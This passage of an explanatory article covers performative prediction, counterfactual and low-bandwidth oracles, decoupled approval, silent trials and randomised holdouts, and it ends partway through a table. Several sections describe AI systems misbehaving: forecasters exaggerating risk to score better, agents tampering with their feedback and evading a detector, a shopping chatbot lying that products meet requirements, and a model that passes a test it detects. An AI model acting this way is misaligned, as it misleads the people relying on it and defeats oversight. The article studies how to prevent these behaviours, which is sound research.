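The best-scoring forecast is 20%, the lowest number that still leads to treatment, which is neither the patient's risk with treatment nor the risk without it. This patient gets the right care, but someone with a 90% risk without treatment would also get a forecast of 20%, so a doctor with one free bed couldn't tell which patient needed it more. The incentive can also lead to needless treatment. For a patient whose risk is 8% without treatment and 5% with it, an honest forecast of 8% has an expected penalty of 0.074,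 while a forecast of 20% again has a penalty of 0.07. The adviser scores best by exaggerating the risk, however bad the treatment's side effects, because treatment makes the complication easier to predict.

This is a case of performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the term, distinguishes two kinds of solution. A *performatively optimal* forecast gets the best score after allowing for its own influence, as 20% does here. A *performatively stable* forecast is the best one for the outcomes it produces. With a proper scoring rule, that makes it *self-confirming*, meaning it is accurate once people have heard it. The patient with the 40% risk has no self-confirming forecast, since a forecast below 20% leads to a risk of 40% and any other forecast leads to a risk of 5%. A developer who kept correcting the forecast to match the latest results would alternate between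 40% and 5%.

Other cases have several self-confirming forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast $r$, so the chance of a run is

$$f(r) = r - \tfrac{3}{2}(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

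Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score doesn't favour a safe bank over one that will probably fail. A forecast of 100% scores better than either, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected penalty of only 0.054. The best-scoring AI therefore announces that the bank is certain to fail, and the bank then usually fails.

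Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like if there is a limit on how strongly people react. But such a rule must make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical for training. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as they like.

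Ordinary supervised training doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because it treats each outcome as given. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that a model can still come to exploit its influence if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers or markets select among models by their results.

### Hiding the answer at random

The *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, answers as if nobody will read what it writes. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe even if the oracle were intelligent enough to talk people into giving it more power, but the same design removes the reward for milder influence. It works as follows:

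1. Someone asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as whether the patient has a complication within 30 days.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. A random draw, which the answer can't affect, determines whether to hide it.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
5. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a fixed reward and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

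Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of hiding the answer, $S(Y,r)$ the score for forecast $r$ when the outcome is $Y$, and $c$ the fixed reward, which Armstrong and O'Rourke set to zero. The expected reward is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[S(Y,r)\mid\text{hidden}] + (1-\varepsilon)\,c.$$

The second term doesn't contain $r$, so nothing the oracle writes in an answer that people read can raise its reward. In the first term nobody has seen the forecast, so the forecast can't affect the outcome. If $q$ is the risk in hidden cases and the score is the negative Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes

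$$-\varepsilon\,[\,q(1-q) + (r-q)^2\,] + (1-\varepsilon)\,c,$$

which is highest when $r = q$. If doctors who receive no forecast leave the patient untreated, $q$ is 40%, and the system reports 40%. In hidden cases this has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for a forecast of 20%. When doctors do read the forecast, they treat the patient and the risk falls to 5%. The forecast may then look wrong, but it doesn't count against the oracle.

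The reward for answers that people read has to be constant. Suppose the system hides 5% of answers and a developer adds a small bonus for users' approval. The oracle loses $0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.002$ on average by changing its forecast from 40% to 20%. If users slightly preferred the lower number, and it earned an extra 0.003 whenever they read it, the oracle would gain $0.95 \times 0.003 \approx 0.0029$ on average, so it would do best to report 20% again.

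*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) proves that if a system can't influence whether an event happens and gets a constant reward whenever it happens, the system behaves as if the event were impossible. For example, someone whose payoff is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet changes their payoff only if the coin lands tails. In the same way, the oracle can assign a high probability to doctors reading its forecast and still gain no reward by preparing for that.

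Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its normal profit if they hid the prediction, but 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if they published it. A company that would normally make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, while the self-confirming prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the published ones, because it had learned what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. This confirms the calculation, but the network was too simple to plan to manipulate anyone, so the experiment doesn't test the design on a system that could.

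### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A bare "yes" or "no" can hardly contain a persuasive argument for giving the AI more power, as a long message might. People always read this oracle's answer, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards.

The list limits how the oracle can influence people but doesn't remove the reward for doing so. For example, a sicker patient might have a 70% risk of a complication without treatment and a 5% risk with it. A low-bandwidth oracle has to predict whether the complication will occur, and doctors treat the patient if it answers yes. "Yes" is then right 5% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, so the oracle answers no, and the patient goes untreated. A counterfactual oracle would answer yes, because 70% of such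 patients have the complication if nobody sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design only for questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. An advantage is that it works for questions with no obvious measure of success. For example, to choose among several research projects, a funder could support both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

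Combining several short answers can undo the protection. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If the designers can't check the first half before they have the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit.

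### Prediction without a reward

A counterfactual oracle can also be a model that has learned only to predict what comes next in a sequence, with no reward to maximise. Its training data would list each patient's details, the forecast, a mark showing whether anyone saw the forecast, and the outcome. To get a forecast for a new patient, the developer adds the "hidden" mark and asks the model what outcome comes next. If the hiding works, the outcome has the same probability whatever forecast appears in the record:

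$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{history, forecast, hidden}) = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{history, hidden}).$$

The developer can then replace "hidden" with "seen" and compare the results. For the original patient, the model should predict a 40% risk if the 40% forecast was hidden and a 5% risk if doctors saw it. The difference shows how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further by hiding answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. No real doctor has to go without a forecast, but the answers are only as good as the model's predictions of what doctors would do without one.

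### Rating an action that the system didn't take

Counterfactual oracles need outcomes that a machine can measure. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to people's approval. At each step, the system takes an action and independently draws another possible action, the *query*, in the same way. A supervisor rates the query, and training makes it more or less likely in future depending on the rating. The system therefore can't raise an action's rating by taking it.

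Suppose a medical adviser can either recommend the right drug plainly, which the doctor would rate 5, or flatter the doctor and recommend a worse drug, which the doctor would rate 4. Flattery also puts the doctor in a good mood, which adds 3 to the next rating they give. If the doctor rates the advice they just received, flattery scores 7 and the plain recommendation scores 5. With decoupled approval, the advice they received still affects their mood, but they rate an option that the adviser drew separately. If the adviser flatters the doctor half the time, good moods raise the average rating of both options by 1.5, so the plain recommendation scores 6.5 and flattery scores 5.5.

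Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where AI agents collected apples. Movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could falsify its own rating by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
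| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which rates each action as a whole and gives the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain by tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

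The mathematical guarantee applies when tampering raises the ratings of all queries equally, as the doctor's good mood did. It doesn't cover advice that raises only its own rating, such as a false argument that makes the doctor favour one drug. The method also depends on the supervisor's approval being accurate, and the experiment used an automatic supervisor that had learned the task from the true rewards. A doctor who can't recognise bad advice will approve of it whether or not the adviser has already given it. Decoupled approval therefore removes one way of influencing the rater but still relies on the rater's opinion, which a counterfactual oracle replaces with the outcome.

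### Can the oracle gain beyond a single question?

The case for the counterfactual oracle depends on rewarding each answer only for its own question. If training rewarded the total score over many questions, an answer that people read today could raise the oracle's total by making tomorrow's questions easier. For example, its answers might persuade a hospital to treat everyone like the original patient by default. The risk in hidden cases would then fall from 40% to 5%, and the expected penalty for an honest forecast from 0.24 to 0.05.

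Developers can prevent this within the training algorithm by giving an answer no credit for later scores. Preventing it is harder when they choose between finished models. A company that keeps whichever oracle had the lowest penalties over the past year would favour one that had made its patients more predictable, even if no training step had rewarded this.

Copies of the oracle can cause the same trouble. Suppose that whenever the system hides a forecast, the doctor asks another copy, which usually answers openly. The copy gives an identical forecast, and that one influences the doctor. A model that always forecasts 20% then gets its patients treated and has an expected penalty of 0.07 in the hidden cases, while one that always forecasts 40% has 0.17, the same as if nothing had been hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again after hiding an answer. The oracle could instead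 forecast as if all its later answers will stay hidden too, but its forecasts would then describe a hospital where doctors keep asking and never get an answer.

A very capable model might also infer that its copies will reason as it does, and coordinate with them without exchanging messages. Rewarding each answer separately creates no incentive for this kind of reasoning, but doesn't make it impossible.

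### Are the hidden cases like the rest?

The oracle learns only from hidden cases, so its other answers will be reliable only if the hidden cases resemble the rest. Choosing them at random is a good way to ensure this, and unlike a fixed training set, the hidden cases keep up with changes in patients and treatments. However, the model mustn't be able to tell in advance which answers the system will hide. If the hospital's software formatted hidden cases differently, the model could learn to forecast accurately in that format without learning how to answer cases in the other format.

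There can also be too few hidden cases to learn from. If a system hides 1% of 10,000 answers, only 100 get a score, and if a complication affects one untreated patient in 100, those cases would include about one example of it. Giving every other answer a reward of zero makes learning even slower. A Brier reward is never above zero, so an answer that people read gets at least as high a reward as a hidden one, whatever it says. The effect averages out because answers are hidden at random, but it adds noise, which developers can avoid by training only on the hidden answers.

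The automatic system must also be able to measure the outcome without anyone reading the answer. For example, asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries that treatment in the hidden cases.

### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". The answer is about a world where nobody reads it, so it doesn't describe the reader's situation if the outcome depends on what the reader believes.

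For a warning, this is often what people want. Doctors need to know that a patient's risk is 40% if they do nothing, and treatment is supposed to make that forecast wrong. But the oracle forecasts what would happen without its *forecast*, which isn't always what would happen without *treatment*. Suppose doctors who see no forecast recognise the danger themselves and treat 80% of these patients. The average risk in hidden cases is then $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 12\%$, and the oracle correctly reports 12%. Doctors who follow the 20% rule will mistake this for the risk without treatment and treat no one, which raises the risk to 40%.

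Doctors could instead ask for a separate forecast for each decision, which for this patient would be 40% without treatment and 5% with it. Neither number depends on how doctors react, but only the forecast for the decision they make can be scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a predictor can exploit this to influence the decision. Suppose a drug would raise the risk of a complication from 40% to 95%. Because 95% is closer to certainty, an honest forecast has a lower expected penalty if the patient takes the drug (0.05) than if they don't (0.24). The adviser could persuade doctors to prescribe the drug by claiming that the risk without it is 99%, and nobody would ever score that false claim. The paper proposes having predictors compete for a fixed total score, so that they don't all benefit when an outcome becomes easier to predict.

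Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities. The set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on all or part of it, or hearing nothing, and the oracle must report the smallest such set. For the original patient, assuming again that doctors don't treat without a forecast, one can build it up as follows:

- Hearing nothing leads to a risk of 40%, so the set must include 40%.
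- Hearing 40% leads to treatment and a risk of 5%, so it must also include 5%.
- Hearing 5% leads back to 40%, and hearing both numbers leads to one or the other, so the set is complete.

The oracle would therefore report "5% or 40%", which is more informative than 20%, though doctors still have to work out which number goes with which decision. The fixed rule also prevents the oracle from choosing among self-confirming forecasts. Heitzig's example is a startup for which forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true once investors heard them, so reporting any single number would partly decide the company's future. But to find the set, the oracle must predict how people would react to many reports it never makes, and outcomes can confirm only its prediction for the report it makes.

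### What does hiding answers cost?

Hiding a good forecast can hurt people. If a hospital hides 5% of its forecasts for 10,000 patients like the original one, 500 patients go untreated. About 200 of them will have a complication, compared with 25 if doctors had seen the forecasts and treated them. Hiding 1% would reduce the extra complications from 175 to 35, but would leave a fifth as many cases to learn from. In an emergency, hiding even 1% may be unacceptable.

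A hospital could hide forecasts only when a delay is safe, but the oracle would then get no training on emergencies. It could also hide forecasts only before doctors start using the system, as in a silent trial, or withhold advice in a small, randomly chosen set of cases. Both are practical designs similar to the counterfactual oracle.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take some inspiration from earlier proposals of this kind, but don't hide individual answers. They would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the consequences of its published predictions. Developers also couldn't use those consequences to choose between versions of the model, so the company in the earlier example couldn't favour an oracle that had made its patients more predictable. Developers could still add the observed outcomes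 to the data for a later model, as evidence about the world. If several self-confirming forecasts were possible, separate software would choose between them by published rules.

### What will the trained model pursue?

Removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee how the finished model will behave. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a deployed system acts as if it were still trying to earn its training reward. That is a reasonable first guess, but a model could score equally well in training while pursuing a different goal.

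The counterfactual design also doesn't discourage manipulation in answers that people read, since those answers earn the same reward whatever they contain. A language model may already have persuasive habits from human writing or from earlier training on approval, and these can persist in its explanations because the score depends only on the number. Having the oracle report only the number would avoid this, but doctors would then have no explanation to check.

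Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor by accident is at most $C \times R$. Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training made them at most a thousand times as common, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards the harm. Both claims rest on arguments about a proposed design rather than measurements of a working system.

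Developers can at least test a finished model by giving it the same patient's data twice, saying once that nobody will see the forecast and once that doctors will follow it. A counterfactual oracle should report 40% both times. If the forecast drops to 20% when the model is told that doctors will follow it, the model has probably learned to take its influence into account. A model that detects the test could still pass it and behave differently in real use.

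## How can outcomes be measured when the advice changes them?

A counterfactual oracle learns from cases in which nobody reads its forecast. Most developers instead have records of cases in which people read the advice, acted on it and so changed what happened next. These records don't show what would have happened without the advice. There are several ways to find out, and most require withholding the advice from some people for a while.

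### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions are the standard example of selective labels. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the defendant returns for trial or commits another crime. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, past decisions therefore hide outcomes that a risk score is supposed to predict.

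Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records, but the judge can tell from talking to them that 50 have a 10% risk of missing their trial and the other 50 have a 50% risk. The judge releases the safer 50, and 5 of them miss their trial. A model trained on these records will give all 100 a risk of 10%. If the court then trusted the model and released everyone, 30 would miss their trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such a model estimates the risk among people a judge chose to release, when the court needs to know the risk among everyone who comes before it. The paper credits Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues with formalising this problem.

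One response is to calculate a range instead of a single number, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does with more sophisticated methods. In the simplest version, anywhere from none to all of the 50 detained defendants might have missed their trial if released, so the total for all 100 would be between 5 and 55. If judges tend to detain riskier people, the lower limit rises to 10. The range is too wide to decide much, but it shows how little the records support the model's 10%.

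Getting an exact number requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two. The first is that, among people who look alike in the data, the judge's decision is unrelated to the outcome, which is false in the example. The second, known as *overlap*, is that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

### Retraining on patients whom the advice saved

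A medical adviser has a slightly different problem, because the hospital usually does see what happens to the patient, but only after treatment. The patient in the previous section had a 40% risk of a complication without treatment and a 5% risk with it. If doctors treat 95% of such patients after the adviser flags them, the records will show a risk of

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 6.75\%.$$

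A model retrained on those records gives the flagged patients a new forecast of 6.75%. This is below the 20% at which doctors treat, so they stop treating these patients and the risk goes back up to 40%.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues call this naive updating. They compare it to a country that vaccinates widely against flu, sees few cases and concludes that it no longer needs the vaccine. The same mistake can affect a single risk factor. If a score shows that a drug leads to emergency admissions, doctors will take patients off it. A new score that links the original prescriptions to the later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

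Repeated updating doesn't reliably correct the error. Suppose the share of patients doctors treat is twice the forecast. The first forecast of 40% leads them to treat 80%, which brings the risk down to 12%. Later forecasts swing by less and less until they settle at about 23.5%. The forecast is then accurate, but doctors treat only 47% of patients, and complications are almost twice as common as they were with the original, inaccurate forecast. If doctors instead treat three times the forecast, up to a maximum of everyone, the forecasts end up alternating between 5% and about 35%. In the model that Liley and colleagues analyse, forecasts fail to settle when people react so strongly that raising the forecast by one point lowers the actual risk by a point or more.

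They also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse once people act on its scores. A hospital might then reject an improvement because the old score had damaged the data.

Recording who received treatment and letting the model take that into account works if doctors choose the untreated 5% more or less at random. But if they skip treatment for patients who look unusually fit, the untreated patients in the records will have a risk well below 40%, and the model will again be too optimistic unless the records also include what the doctors saw.

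### A harmful model can become more accurate

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking whether its predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail badly. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients who are likely to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

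The results might look like this, with invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. Accuracy is again the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Survival with a slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with a fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| Model's accuracy | 0.60 | 0.71 |

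If a model's advice leads to twenty more deaths within six months among patients it predicted would die, its accuracy goes up. Good advice can lower a model's accuracy, because successful treatment of the high-risk patients it flags makes their outcomes more like everyone else's.

van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. Even there, a rise in accuracy can mean harm or benefit depending on the earlier policy and on whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. They also show that if the model's probabilities match the results both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed anyone's outcome and was no use for making decisions. A hospital therefore needs to know how patients do with and without the advice, which accuracy alone can't tell it.

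### Running the adviser in silence

In silent mode, a model makes predictions about live cases, but the people making the decisions can't see those predictions. The model therefore can't influence the outcomes, so they can be used for testing or training. Penda Health did this for the clinicians in its comparison group.

*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) shows why a model should be tested silently, with its predictions hidden from clinicians, before anyone relies on it. The team had built a model to detect obstructed kidneys in infants, with an accuracy of 0.90. In the silent test, accuracy fell to 0.50, so clinicians would have received predictions no better than chance if the hospital had put the model straight into use. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences,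 accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent data.

British hospitals have used silent mode too. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The hospital stored the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over the first half of 2024 without showing them to clinicians. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a similar test of a system that reads chest X-rays. One purpose of that test was to rule out any risk that radiologists would rely on the system too much.

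The main drawback of silent mode is delay, since nobody benefits from the advice while it is hidden. Silent mode also can't show whether clinicians will use the advice well. Once the hospital starts showing the advice, it no longer gets outcomes unaffected by the advice, even though patients and treatments keep changing. Silent records, like the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, describe the risk under usual care, not the risk without treatment.

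Researchers have no agreed way to run these tests. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) notes that silent trials have received less attention than model development or clinical evaluation. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how researchers run the trials and what they measure. A developer's statement that a product has passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of how the trial was run and what it measured.

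### Letting some fraud through

Stripe, an online payments company, found a way to keep collecting outcomes that its fraud model hadn't influenced, even after launch. The model gives each payment a fraud score, and Stripe blocks those that score too high. The cardholder can't dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe doesn't find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained that a model retrained on the remaining payments can perform much worse than the original. The larger cause is that the first model removed most of the obvious fraud from the data, although people tend to blame fraudsters for adapting.

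Stripe's solution was to let a few of the payments it would normally block go through at random. Each of these then has to stand in for the similar payments that Stripe did block. If a payment had a probability $p$ of going through, it gets a weight of $1/p$. Let $A$ be 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not, and let $y$ be 1 if it is fraudulent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A\,y}{p}\right] = p \times \frac{y}{p} = y,$$

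so on average the weighted total equals the amount of fraud there would have been if Stripe had blocked nothing.

Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the limit of 50. Stripe lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent. With a weight of 20 each, those 4,000 represent 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments have low scores, so the model catches about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, 10,000 of the 14,000 observed frauds would have low scores, and a new model would learn that most fraud looks like legitimate payments.

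A flat 5% is wasteful, because Stripe learns little from letting through a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent. It is better to let through more of the payments that score just above 50 and hardly any of those near 100. The company can then set a budget, such as allowing $10,000 of fraud a month, and spend most of it on the payments the model is least certain about.

The estimates become less stable when a few payments carry very large weights. If one in 10,000 payments with the highest score goes through, that payment gets a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tried to track its model over 90-day periods, the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe has to let through or block the whole checkout session. A hospital would similarly need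 to randomise patients rather than individual warnings.

The same records can be used to test any number of new models and blocking limits, whereas an ordinary experiment compares only the versions that a company runs. But fraud is an easy case because Stripe's system makes the decision itself, the harm is mostly financial, and cardholders usually report the fraud within about two months.

### How many cases should be held out?

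In medicine, a holdout would be a random group of patients whose doctors don't receive the adviser's score. Developers would retrain the model only on data from these patients. The group has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it loses the benefit of the score.

A simplified calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose there are $N$ patients and $n$ of them are in the holdout. Going without the score costs each of these $k$ on average. For everyone else, the cost of errors in the next model is $c/n$ each, which falls as the holdout grows. The total is

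$$nk + (N-n)\frac{c}{n},$$

and it is lowest when $n = \sqrt{cN/k}$. A hospital system with four times as many patients therefore needs a holdout only twice as large, and each patient is half as likely to be in it.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) apply a more general version of this calculation to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk, so a retrained score would underestimate the danger to the women whom the earlier score had led doctors to treat. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout is 10,271 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size doesn't seem to matter much. They advise erring on the large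 side, because the total harm can rise much faster when the holdout is too small.

These figures are an example of the calculation and not a recommended number of women to hold out, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more cases. Holdouts for retraining are not yet standard in medicine. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee these systems, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor and adapt models in routine practice.

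### Randomising who sees the advice

Hiding advice at random also shows whether it helps. If doctors treat 80% of patients like the original one without the adviser and 95% with it, complications fall from 12% to 6.75%. A hospital that randomly shows the advice for half of these patients would need about 480 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it hid the advice for only 5% of them, about 310 patients would go without it instead of 480, but the hospital would need about 6,200 patients in total instead of 960, which would take much longer.

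Doctors may learn from the advice and apply it to patients for whom it is hidden, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. One solution is to randomise whole clinics. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every clinic eventually gets the tool, in a random order, and researchers compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions a trial of this kind in Welsh primary care, which introduced a score for patients' risk of emergency hospital admission.

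Randomised trials of medical AI are no longer rare. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86, 70 of which reported a positive result on their main outcome. That is encouraging, though researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. The trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends first using silent trials and existing records to choose which models are worth the cost.

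### Learning from judges who disagree

Existing procedures sometimes already include randomisation. For example, courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues used this to compare an algorithm's recommendations with judges' decisions.

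Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss their trial. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 miss it. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, the additional 300 people account for 90 missed trials, so their risk is 30%, which could not be calculated from the strict judge's records alone.

Researchers can also use the lenient judge's records to test a model. The model picks the 600 safest of the 900 people released, and researchers count how many of those 600 missed their trial. If only 45 missed it, the model did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

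A hospital could do something similar if patients see whichever doctor is on duty. Suppose one doctor treats 95% of patients like the original one and sees complications in 6.75%, while another treats 50% and sees them in 22.5%. The risk falls by 3.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the treatment rate. Extending that trend gives a risk of 40% if no one is treated and 5% if everyone is, which is correct. This works only if the doctors see similar patients, differ in nothing else that affects complications and don't choose whom to treat according to risk or likely benefit. Doctors do choose this way, so the extended trend may be wrong.

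This method burdens patients the least, because nobody has to go without advice. But it can't show what would have happened if the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained had been released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no lenient judges to learn from. One suggestion is to assume that anyone whom every judge would have detained would have failed to return. This may often be right, but the label then comes from the judges' opinion, and if they all share a prejudice, there will be no outcomes to show that they are wrong.

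### Scoring an option that nobody chose

An adviser that compares several options is harder to score because only the chosen option produces a result. This is how the adviser in the previous section could improve its score with a false 99% forecast, which led doctors to prescribe a drug that raises the risk from 40% to 95%.

One apparent fix is to choose the other option occasionally. Suppose that in a random 5% of cases, doctors take the option that looks worse. The table gives the expected Brier penalty (lower is better).

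| How doctors choose and score | Honest forecasts | False claim of 99% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always take the better-looking option | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Take the other option 5% of the time | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| The same, with each penalty divided by the chance of that choice | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the adviser rarely has to pay for the lie. Dividing by the chance of the choice, as Stripe does, makes up for this. If option $a$ has a chance $p_a$ of being chosen and its forecast has an expected penalty $L_a$, the overall expected penalty is

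$$\sum_a p_a \times \frac{L_a}{p_a} = \sum_a L_a.$$

The chances cancel out, so the adviser can't gain by influencing the choice, and its best strategy is to be honest about every option. This fails if any option has no chance of being chosen, because the forecast for that option never counts.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in *decision markets*, where several experts bet on what each option would lead to and someone uses their forecasts to decide. Othman and Sandholm (2010) examined the natural rule of always choosing the option with the best forecast, and found that many standard scoring rules then give even a single expert bad incentives. They constructed a scoring rule that works for a single expert, but proved that an expert in a market can always gain by exaggerating. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out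 when a market does reward honesty. According to the summary in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), it does so only when the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this method sometimes requires people to do what they believe is worse. In the example, 5 of every 100 patients would take a drug that raises their risk by 55 points, causing almost three additional complications, which no hospital could allow. Giving the drug to fewer patients would do less harm, but the penalties would be so rare and large that training on them would be slow and erratic. The method is more realistic for choices between options that experts consider about equally good, such as two standard drugs.

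Developers who want only a recommendation can instead reward the adviser whenever the patient avoids a complication, whichever option the doctor chose. Honest advice then earns the reward 60% of the time and the lie 5%. However, the adviser has no reason to get its probabilities right as long as it ranks the options correctly. It can learn which option is better only if the training data include results from both.

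### Rating the advice after seeing what it led to

When real outcomes would take too long to arrive or cause too much harm, a model can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing people the simulated consequences of advice before asking them to rate it. The name is short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Their main test is a shop with a chatbot:

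1. The chatbot sees the features of three products, but the customer doesn't. The customer may need something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The customer asks questions, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A separate model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and says which was better. Training favours the chatbot's behaviour in the preferred one.

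A language model played the customer during training. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. In the simulations, this second chatbot's ratings rose while customers made worse purchases. It learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

The researchers then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Real benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable one at the lowest available price.

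| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
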